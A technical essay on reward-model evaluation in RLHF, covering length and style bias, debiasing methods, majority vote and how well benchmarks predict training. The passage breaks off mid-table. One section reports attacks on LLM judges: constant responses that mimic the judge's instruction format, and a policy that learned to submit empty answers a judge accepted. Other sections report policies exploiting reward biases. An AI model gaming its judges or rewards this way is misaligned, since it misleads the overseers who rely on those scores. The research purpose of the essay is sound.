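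Taste and noise probably both contribute a lot. Separating them would require several people to label the same pairs more than once, and each of the studies above measures only one of the two. Whatever the split, the labels limit achievable accuracy to well below 100%, so a margin of 5.8 points is a larger share of the achievable margin than it first appears.

### What an average can hide

So far this has been a defence of small margins. The case against them starts from the fact that overall accuracy is a weighted average of two conditional accuracies: one for pairs where the baseline is right, and one for pairs where it is wrong. With the WebGPT figures:

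61.5% = 55.7% × (accuracy when people preferred the longer answer) + 44.3% × (accuracy when they preferred the shorter one)

Many combinations satisfy this equation.

| Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | How often the model picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 61.5% | 51% |
| 75% | 45% | 66% |
| 85% | 32% | 77% |
| 100% | 13% | 94% |

All four hypothetical reward models have the same accuracy and the same margin. The model in the top row does not use length, the one in the third row is wrong on two-thirds of the pairs where a short answer won, and the one in the bottom row does little more than measure length.

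Label errors alone can produce some gap between the two columns. If longer answers are better slightly more often, a disproportionate share of the labels favouring short answers will be mistakes. With the earlier 16% error rate, a perfect scorer would agree with the label on 88% of the pairs where the label favours the longer answer and 79% of the pairs where it favours the shorter one. Label errors can therefore explain a gap of nine points, but not one anywhere near fifty.

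Gaps of that size do occur. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer. Five public reward models matched those votes only 32.8% of the time on average, with a range of 20.3% to 50.7%. Chatbot Arena voters favour long answers more strongly than WebGPT's annotators do, so a perfect scorer would match a smaller share of these votes. Length alone matches 65.1% of Chatbot Arena votes, and at the same error rate a perfect scorer would match about 67% of the votes for shorter answers, still far more than the five models did.

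Editing each model's final layer to weaken its dependence on features such as length and confident tone raised the average to 50.8%. That is a large improvement, but random guessing would do about as well on these pairs. Removing a preference for length does not by itself give a model a better basis for choosing between responses.

Another test for reliance on length is to balance the training pairs to remove the length signal. When Singhal and colleagues did this, accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, below the length heuristic, but the reward models for Stack (61.9%) and RLCD (73.1%) still beat the heuristic, so they had learned something besides length. The team also sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between score and length. It fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD, so balancing the pairs barely reduced the length bias there.

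In another change to the training data, the team added pairs in which the losing answer came from a different prompt, which rewards attention to relevance. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets (62.5%, 72.6% and 80%), while the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to 0.35. The reward models trained with and without these pairs therefore beat the length heuristic by nearly the same margin, even though one depended on length much more than the other.

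To see where the dependence on length comes from, Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data. For each pair, they recorded the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Most of these differences stayed near zero, so the reward models had learned little from most pairs. Where the difference was large in either direction, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. The models seem to have learned about length from a few easy examples.

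Stiennon and colleagues tested for the same weakness by having labelers make small edits to improve summaries. Other people then compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher in 89.2% of cases, and people preferred it in 88.6%. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model scored it higher in only 62.6% of cases, while people preferred it in 76.4%. (The supplement gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) Averaged over all edits, the reward model was within two points of the human judges, but the gap on shortening edits was at least ten points. The larger model also scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, which is close to chance, while the smaller and generally less accurate model did so 84.6% of the time.

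### Style-controlled pairs

Natural pairs mix style with content, so researchers have built sets that vary them separately. RM-Bench starts with a right and a wrong answer to the same question, both detailed and formatted with headings and lists. As *Patterning in Practice* describes it, a language model rewrites each answer into a detailed plain-text version and a short one. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the richer style in the three easy comparisons, and the wrong answer does in the three hard ones. A rule that always picks the richer style gets 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

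The gap between the easy and hard scores measures how much a reward model depends on style when content is held fixed. The model that fell from 87.6% on the easy pairs to 42.0% on the hard pairs had learned something about content, since a model that judged only style would have scored zero on the hard pairs. But style often outweighed content in its judgements. The five models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 52.5% on the hard pairs.

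Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested whether reward models favour formatting when the content is identical. They removed bold text, lists or emojis from responses that contained them and checked which version each model scored higher, using 200 pairs for each feature. A model that ignored the feature would score each version higher about half the time. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as their ground truth, scored the version with bold text higher 98% of the time but showed almost no preference for lists (50.5%). Chatbot Arena users showed a much weaker preference for bold text, which appeared in 7.6% of the responses they preferred and 4.5% of those they rejected.

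The same team also measured how little biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It favoured lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5% of the time. Then they mixed in a few pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted version labelled as the winner. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 77.5% and the preference for bold text to 88%.

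This matters when interpreting a margin because the change could hardly show up in overall accuracy. If the test set contained such pairs in the same proportion, they could move its accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

Some biases are weaker. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models, and finds that this bias accounts for about 1% of the variation in score rankings on average, but between 4% and 16% for some individual models.

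### How many pairs it takes to establish a margin

A five-point margin on a small test set may also be due to chance. Because the reward model and the baseline judge the same pairs, the right check is a paired test such as McNemar's. It uses only the pairs that exactly one of them judges correctly, since the other pairs don't show which is better.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs. On 125 of them the reward model is right and the length heuristic is wrong, and on 75 the heuristic is right and the model is wrong. The model's margin is 50 pairs, or five percentage points. If the two were equally good, each of those 200 pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, and the difference would have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. A difference of 50 is 3.5 times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In a test set of only 200 pairs, the same proportions give 25 against 15,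 a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, which isn't enough to rule out chance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true margin at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs should be roughly:

n = 7.85 × (share of pairs on which exactly one is right) / margin²

| Share of pairs on which exactly one is right | Pairs needed for a five-point margin |
|---|---|
| 20% | 630 |
| 30% | 940 |
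| 50% | 1,570 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs needed to establish it. A reward model that relies on length needs fewer pairs, because it disagrees with the length heuristic less often. The hypothetical model with conditional accuracies of 85% and 32% would disagree with the heuristic on about 23% of pairs, while the one that ignores length would disagree on about 49%.

Many published comparisons are smaller than this. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a public reward model picked the human winner 57.3% of the time on 195 programming prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 64%, so the true figure could be chance or almost as high as length alone scores on Chatbot Arena. RM-Bench, according to *RightDiff* (2026), has 529 prompts in mathematics but only 129 in chat. Nine style pairings per prompt give 1,161 chat comparisons, but these reuse the same content,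 so the effective sample is closer to 129. PPE is much larger. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides 16,038 human preference pairs in PPE, enough to detect a margin of between 1 and 1.6 points over the range in the table.

Testing whether a reward model relies on a baseline takes much less data because the effects are much larger. About two dozen pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer would usually be enough to distinguish a reward model that gets 32% of them right from one that gets 61.5%.

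## Training and selecting with a trivial reward instead of a learned one

Removing a learned reward tests more directly what it adds. Singhal and colleagues replaced their reward models with a formula that measures only length and reran the same training. The resulting policies won about as often as those trained with the learned reward models.

### Training on length alone

The team used the three datasets on which it had measured the length heuristic: WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. For each one, it started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to imitate example answers. It then ran PPO once with the learned reward model and once with this reward:

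reward = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

Here len(y) is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and L is a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores 1, and one of 200 scores 0.72. The formula ignores the prompt and the answer's wording. It still involves some human judgement, because the team picked targets that let answers grow without becoming too long.

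Simulated annotators from *AlpacaFarm* then compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's on 500 held-out prompts. The table shows how often the new answers won and, in brackets, their average length in tokens. The starting policy averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, 203 on Stack and 59 on RLCD. For the last row, the team did no training and instead sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest.

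| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so these results can't distinguish the learned reward from the length reward on any of the datasets. On WebGPT, the learned reward more than doubled the length of the answers, while the length reward got nearly the same win rate with 18 extra tokens.

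However, all of these comparisons are against the starting policy. Two policies can each beat it 58% of the time for different reasons, and a head-to-head comparison might still favour one of them.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length

To see what the learned reward had taught the policy, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after ordinary PPO by length, in 20-token buckets. Within each bucket, they subtracted the average score before training from the average score after it. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket.

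Suppose short answers score 0 on average and long ones score 1, and the starting policy writes 80% short answers. Its average score is 0.2. After training, it writes 80% long answers, and short answers now average 0.1 and long ones 1.1, so the overall average is 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but the gain at equal length is only 0.1, or 14% of the total.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
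| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of total | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because answers before and after training differed so much in length that few buckets contained both. With the weight of the KL penalty tripled, WebGPT answers stayed near 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%, though the total gain was then only 0.20. The 53% for Stack may also overstate the quality of its reward model, because the starting policy's answers were already close to the 256-token limit, which left little to gain by writing more.

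The measure also counts any improvement that requires extra words as an effect of length. If a policy learns to add a necessary step to its explanations, its answers move to a longer bucket and the improvement is attributed to length. The shares are therefore better read as a lower bound on what the reward model contributed beyond rewarding longer answers.

### Objections to the length-only result

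The simulated annotators may simply prefer long answers, in which case a length reward, like a learned one, would win by making answers longer. Singhal and colleagues respond with the longest-of-eight comparison. On WebGPT and RLCD, the length-trained policy beat the starting policy more often than the longest of eight samples did, even though its answers were shorter (118 tokens against 141 on WebGPT, and 98 against 117 on RLCD). The comparison is weak evidence on Stack, where the two methods produced answers of almost equal length and won almost equally often.

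This shows that the judges don't reward length as such, but they may not be neutral about it. The longest of eight samples is often long because something went wrong, such as a repeated sentence, whereas training changes what a typical answer looks like. A judge that moderately favours length could still prefer the trained policy.

Another objection is that longer answers may be better. One WebGPT prompt asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The starting policy picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO with the learned reward, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and went through the other options. But when asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the trained policy padded its answer, for example by saying that some people choose to stay in one position. Both kinds of lengthening raise the average length, and a win rate doesn't distinguish between them. Even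 if length is a real merit on these tasks, the comparison still counts against the reward models, because the developers could have got the same benefit by rewarding length, without collecting any preference data.

The length-trained policy's results also depend partly on the KL penalty. Without it, the policy's win rate fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD and from 56% to 53% on WebGPT, even though its answers got longer. The team suggests that repetitive text is improbable under the starting policy, so the penalty discourages padding and favours more descriptive writing as a way to reach the target length. If so, "length alone" is an incomplete description of the method, because the reward favours longer answers but the starting policy's probabilities determine what they contain. Standard PPO benefits from the same penalty, so the comparison is fair, but a decent win rate after PPO is weak evidence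 of a good reward model.

### Summaries, and rewards based on a reference answer

Stiennon and colleagues found that length mattered less. When people judged the summaries, differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained policy and the supervised policy of the same size. After adjustment for length, people still preferred the feedback-trained policy's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, down roughly five points.

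The team kept only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens and asked for summaries under 48, so a policy had no room to double its output length as it did on WebGPT. The project also had three times as many labels as WebGPT and trained its labelers closely. Either difference could explain why the learned reward helped more.

The same team tried selecting summaries by ROUGE, a word-overlap score. They generated n summaries, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and asked labelers to judge its quality. As n grew, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than when they selected with the reward model. ROUGE did worse even though it scored each summary against a human-written one, which the reward model was not given.

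Five years later, Chang and colleagues got a much better result with the related score BLEU. They trained three models with GRPO, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the reward, and compared the results with training the models to imitate the reference answers. The table gives average scores over four instruction-following benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, BLEU |
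|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and scored slightly higher on Llama, where plain imitation beat both. Human evaluators rated the BLEU-trained policy's answers about as highly as those of the policy trained on the reward model. GRPO alone doesn't explain the gain, since the larger Qwen model reached only 35.3 with random rewards. All methods trained on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. This doesn't seem to have favoured BLEU, since training with the reward model worked no better when the reward model selected the prompts.

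Much of the difference from the 2020 result is probably due to how good the references were relative to the policy. The summarisation policy was already better than its references. Chang and colleagues instead trained small models on answers written by people and by stronger systems such as ChatGPT, so outputs that resembled the references more closely were usually better. A word-overlap reward can therefore replace a learned one while the policy still has something to learn from the references.

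### Taking length out of the reward

If length drives so much of the gain, one remedy is to stop rewarding it. Singhal and colleagues first tried changes to PPO: a larger KL penalty, discarding long answers, rescaling the scores and subtracting a length penalty. Answers still grew in every successful run, and the reward was always lower than with standard PPO. On two of the three datasets, the length penalty stopped the reward from rising.

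Changing the reward model worked better in one case. Training the Stack reward model on length-balanced pairs led to a policy that averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting policy, and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. The same change made the RLCD policy worse.

Later methods also mostly modify the reward model. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives it two output layers, or heads, whose scores add up to the full reward, and trains that sum to predict people's choices. Extra loss terms push one head's score to correlate as strongly as possible with response length and the other's to have no correlation with it. *ODIN* then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other head's score.

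On a test set of assistant conversations, the correlation between reward score and answer length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have been only about four points less accurate than the original reward model.

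GPT-4 rated policies trained on the quality head higher than other policies writing at similar lengths. Eight students who compared answers to 60 prompts per matchup also preferred them. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token also helped, but less.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) corrected a reward model's scores for answer length without changing the model. Their method fits a smooth curve to a large batch of scored answers to estimate the typical score at each length, then subtracts that estimate from each answer's score. The corrected score measures how much better or worse an answer scores than is typical for its length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

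The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, but it still raised the average *RewardBench* score of 33 public reward models by 3.1 points, while a simple penalty of 0.001 per character raised it by 2.2. The largest drop for any model was about one point.

The team also used the corrected scores for training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the winner of each pair without reinforcement learning. They measured the result by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. This win rate statistically adjusts the judge's verdicts for differences in response length.

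| Policy and reward model | Before | Original scores | Length penalty | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

The simple penalty achieved 42% to 85% of calibration's improvement over the original scores. Both corrections also reduced how much DPO lowered performance on eight other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With the first pair of models, for example, DPO lowered the average on those benchmarks from 62.7 to 60.5 using the original scores and to 61.9 using calibrated ones.

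A fixed penalty assumes that each extra word adds the same amount of undeserved reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, which appeared in 2025 and in a conference version in 2026, finds that it doesn't. In its reward models, the score rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. The method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction while still matching people's choices. The two networks take turns, eight steps at a time. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

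| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Length-controlled win rate, best-of-8 | Length-controlled win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 | 58.6 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 57.7 |
| Two heads | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 | 58.9 |
| Fitted bias | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 62.2 |

Overall accuracy hardly changes between the rows, but the gap between the two kinds of pairs shrinks from 24 points to 8. The policies also improved. Even without adjusting for length, the win rate after DPO rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. The same study cautions that people may have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them, so removing all correlation with length may remove part of a real preference.

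The two-head model did much worse in a separate test. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, rebuilt it on a smaller 3-billion-parameter model and used it for PPO. The resulting policy's length-controlled win rate was 12%, compared with 19% for PPO with an ordinary reward model and 17% for the starting policy. Its responses were half as long as those of either other policy, and lower in quality.

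The study's own method has a language model rewrite answers, either changing the length while keeping the content or making the content worse while keeping the length. Training on the resulting pairs produced a policy with a length-controlled win rate of 37%. Its ordinary win rate was only four points above that of the standard PPO policy (32.6% against 28.5%), so most of the apparent gain comes from the adjustment for its shorter answers. All the reward models in the study scored between 48% and 51% on *RewardBench*, where guessing gets 50%. Removing the length bias did not lower their scores on that test, but they had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

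These results suggest that developers can remove most of the length bias while losing about a point of accuracy or less, and that policies usually improve as a result. How much they improve varies a lot with the base model and the measure.

Outputs still grow too long in current training. When *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO, the model's average answer on one benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward by length within each group of answers raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 at almost the original length. The growth had a different source in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models. The reward model saw only the final answer, but the reasoning before it kept getting longer. Debiasing the reward model would not have fixed this, so the developers added a bonus for short reasoning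 that only high-quality answers could earn.

### A constant answer that beats the judges

Nearly all the win rates above come from language models acting as judges. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested such judges with "null models", which return the same text whatever the prompt. Unlike the length experiment, which used a trivial reward, this one uses a trivial policy and tests whether the judge detects it.

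Giving the same response to every prompt usually fails. Constants such as "Pick me!", or a paragraph declaring that the response meets every criterion, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. But a constant that imitates the layout of the judge's own instructions got a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. The judge treats part of the response as part of those instructions, so it ends up comparing two empty responses, and it tends to favour whichever comes first. An automated search for a better opening raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. The improved text also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two similar benchmarks. None of the benchmarks' prompts were used to design it.

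Before the search, the constant cheating answer had an ordinary win rate of 59.5%, and adjusting for length added 17 points because the answer was short. Length-controlled win rates correct for the judge's known bias toward longer answers, but they can also raise the score of an answer that is short for a bad reason.

This attack doesn't undermine the length-only result. The length-only policy was trained without a judge's verdicts, so training had no way to lead it to such a text, and the ordinary constants failed, which shows that an empty answer isn't enough to win. The risk is greater when the judge supplies the reward. In a mathematics experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a policy trained against an unprotected judge ended up submitting empty answers, which the judge marked correct.

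The judge that Zheng and colleagues fooled, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, is long out of date, but the weakness persists. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges could approve superficial text with no real solution, even when they had the correct answer to compare it with. Neither using a larger judge nor asking it to reason first reliably helped. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey from March 2026, still lists this among the known vulnerabilities.

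Training the judge on examples of the trick works fairly well. It substantially reduced false approvals in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, and in *AdvJudge-Zero* it cut them by 94%, from an average of 655 per training run to 42. This protects the judge against known kinds of text, but a policy in training keeps searching for new ones.

### Reward models against majority vote

For problems with a definite answer, another trivial rule is majority vote: the policy generates n solutions, and the most common final answer is selected. This requires no training and uses none of the reasoning in the solutions, so a reward model that picks the best of n solutions ought to beat it.

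Early results supported that expectation. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a "verifier" to choose among sampled solutions to school mathematics problems. Their verifier was an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a process reward model, which scores each step, on human labels for individual steps. It selected correct solutions more often than either an outcome reward model or majority vote.

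Step labels from people are expensive, so later projects often generate them automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes the best-known method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish a partial solution several times and labels the last step of that partial solution correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. To score a complete solution, developers commonly take the lowest of its step scores.

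The handbook also repeats the usual claim that selection by a process reward model beats majority vote because the model can tell good reasoning from bad behind the same answer. That ability is useful for training but doesn't help much in selection, since choosing the better-reasoned of two solutions with the same answer leaves the result unchanged.

Automatic step labels are also unreliable. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPRM* that labels based on finishing a solution are noisy, because different attempts can give the same step different labels. Labels from a language model acting as judge can change with the wording of its instructions. The paper's method derives each step's label from final results alone, and the resulting reward model was better at picking solutions than existing open process reward models.

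Majority vote is a high bar when the policy is good. In *SCAN* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions per problem, and majority vote got the following scores:

| Problem set | Majority vote, n = 8 |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 96.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 87.3% |
| College Math | 47.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 43.0% |

On GSM8K, even a perfect scorer could add no more than 3.1 points.

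A theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) explains when voting works. Let p₁ be the probability that one sampled solution ends in the correct answer, and p₂, p₃ and so on the probabilities of the different wrong answers. If the correct answer is the most likely one, then:

P(majority vote is right) ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−n(√p₁ − √pₖ)²), summed over the wrong answers

Suppose the policy is right only 40% of the time and its errors are spread over six wrong answers at 10% each. With 64 samples, majority vote is right at least 99% of the time because, although most solutions are wrong, each wrong answer usually gets far fewer votes than the correct one.

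If some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the bound turns around:

P(majority vote is right) ≤ exp(−n(√pₖ − √p₁)²)

If a model gives the correct answer in 20% of samples and a common mistake in 40%, majority vote is right at most 11% of the time with 64 samples and about 1% with 128, so drawing more samples makes it less accurate. A learned scorer can do better here because it may detect the flaw in a popular solution.

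Best-of-n relies on the single highest score, so one wrong solution that the reward model overrates can spoil the result, and a larger n makes this more likely. Score-weighted voting is a compromise between best-of-n and majority voting. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as adding up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. If five solutions end in 12 with scores of 0.3 each, and three end in 15 with scores of 0.8 each, majority voting picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 2.4 to 1.5. The result depends on all the scores, and a minority answer can win if the reward model rates its solutions much more highly.

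*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) compares majority vote with process reward models at n = 128, using solutions from GPT-4o. In two of three comparisons on GSMPlus, a set of altered school problems, majority vote did much worse than the process reward models. On MATH, combining the two gave the best results. One version accepts the majority answer when enough solutions agree and otherwise uses the reward model to choose. Where majority vote did badly, combining the two did no better than the reward model alone.

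Results outside mathematics are also mixed. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested its process reward model on seven sets of logic problems with n = 8. With solutions from a Qwen model, the reward model beat majority vote on six of the seven sets and averaged 61.5% against 54.0%. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, it beat majority vote on three sets and lost on four. For the Llama solutions, the paper reports averages of 59.1% for the reward model and 57.4% for majority vote, but the seven majority-vote scores it lists average 60.9%, which would put majority vote ahead.

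Running the scorer also takes computation that could be used to generate more samples to vote on. The process reward models that *TrajSelector* (2025) lists have around 7 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policies they score. *TrajSelector* instead uses a 0.6-billion-parameter scorer that draws on the policy's internal representations. Voting isn't an option for summaries and chat, because two good answers almost never match word for word.

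## Why accuracy alone does not predict how well a policy trains

For summaries and chat, developers must choose among many learned reward models. Training a policy with each candidate would show which is best, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this prohibitively expensive. Most developers go by benchmark accuracy instead. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questioned that practice early on, and several teams have since trained policies with many reward models and compared the results with the benchmark scores. Accuracy helps rule out bad reward models but is much less useful for choosing among decent ones.

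### Similar scores, different policies

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better response. On three benchmarks of response pairs, the two had almost the same accuracy, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
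| PPE (human votes) | 65.2 | 65.1 |

The team then used each reward model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of chat, science, code and instruction following, but with RRM-32B, its average score on those tests collapsed.

The team's explanation is that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In the paper's example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The better response is sympathetic, but the reward model picks it because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write lists instead of being sympathetic. By the team's count, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

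Lai and colleagues also define a fidelity score, the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound reason. This score correlated with the trained policies' average results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while plain accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

This contrast depends heavily on one of the seven policies, the one trained with RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations for accuracy rise to between 0.65 and 0.81, not far below the 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Accuracy therefore ranked most of these reward models fairly well but did not predict RRM-32B's failure.

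A comparison within one model family is better evidence for the explanation. The team trained two reward models from Qwen3-14B, rewarding one for every correct verdict and the other only for correct verdicts with sound reasons.

| Reward model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Average result of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
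| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy but lowered fidelity, which is how well a model's reasons match the reference reasons, and the policy hardly benefited. However, fidelity may partly measure agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini's own reasons had the lowest error rates of any model tested.

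Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a small reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and used them to train the same reasoning model. The smallest scored 92.0% on the original *RewardBench* and the largest 95.2%. With the smallest, the policy improved on the chat benchmark ArenaHard mainly by writing longer answers, and its score was substantially lower after adjusting for style. With the largest, answer length stayed much more stable, the style-adjusted score was the highest of all, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher than with the smallest.

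*RewardBench* ranked those two in the right order, but a three-point gap gives little indication that one of them will mostly teach the policy to write longer responses. Wang and colleagues report that reward models with low benchmark scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not reliably produce the best one.

### How far benchmark scores predict results

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts training results also depends on the benchmark. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on multilingual questions about culture. They fitted a straight line to predict each policy's result from its reward model's benchmark score. With scores from M-RewardBench, a translated version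 of *RewardBench*, the line explained less than 10% of the variation between policies (r² below 0.1). With scores from CARB, the team's own benchmark of cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, it explained more than 60%.

Both tests used the same kind of accuracy measure and differed only in content. A benchmark predicts training results better when it covers what the policy has to learn. The better predictor was the team's own benchmark, which calls for some caution, but the result is plausible because translated general questions reveal little about how well a reward model handles Korean idioms.

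Malik and colleagues compared reward models in best-of-n sampling and in PPO training. In the best-of-n test, a policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The correlation between a reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable model trained with DPO scored 60.3. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but benchmark accuracy made little difference among most of those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, which produced policies close to 60.3.

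Part of the contrast comes from the range of scores. A correlation over 113 reward models, from very poor to very good, can be high even if the benchmark can't separate the good ones from one another. The contrast also comes from how the reward models are used. PPO depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and because it keeps changing the policy, the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it scored at the start.

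Some claimed correlations between benchmark scores and policy performance are too weak to use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what suits a particular user. Scores on this benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-n results. For two older benchmarks, the correlations with PPO results were 0.03 and 0.14. But the comparison used only six reward models and a policy with half a billion parameters. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The narrow error bars reported for each model's accuracy measure uncertainty in that model's score, not how well the six models represent reward models in general.

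### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. They define reward variance, for a given prompt, as:

reward variance = E[(r(x, y) − average reward)²], with y sampled from the current policy

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples from the policy. Unlike accuracy, it depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and it weights outputs by how often the policy produces them.

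Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt equally often, and almost never writes a fifth, which is gibberish. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Output | Probability | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 25% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
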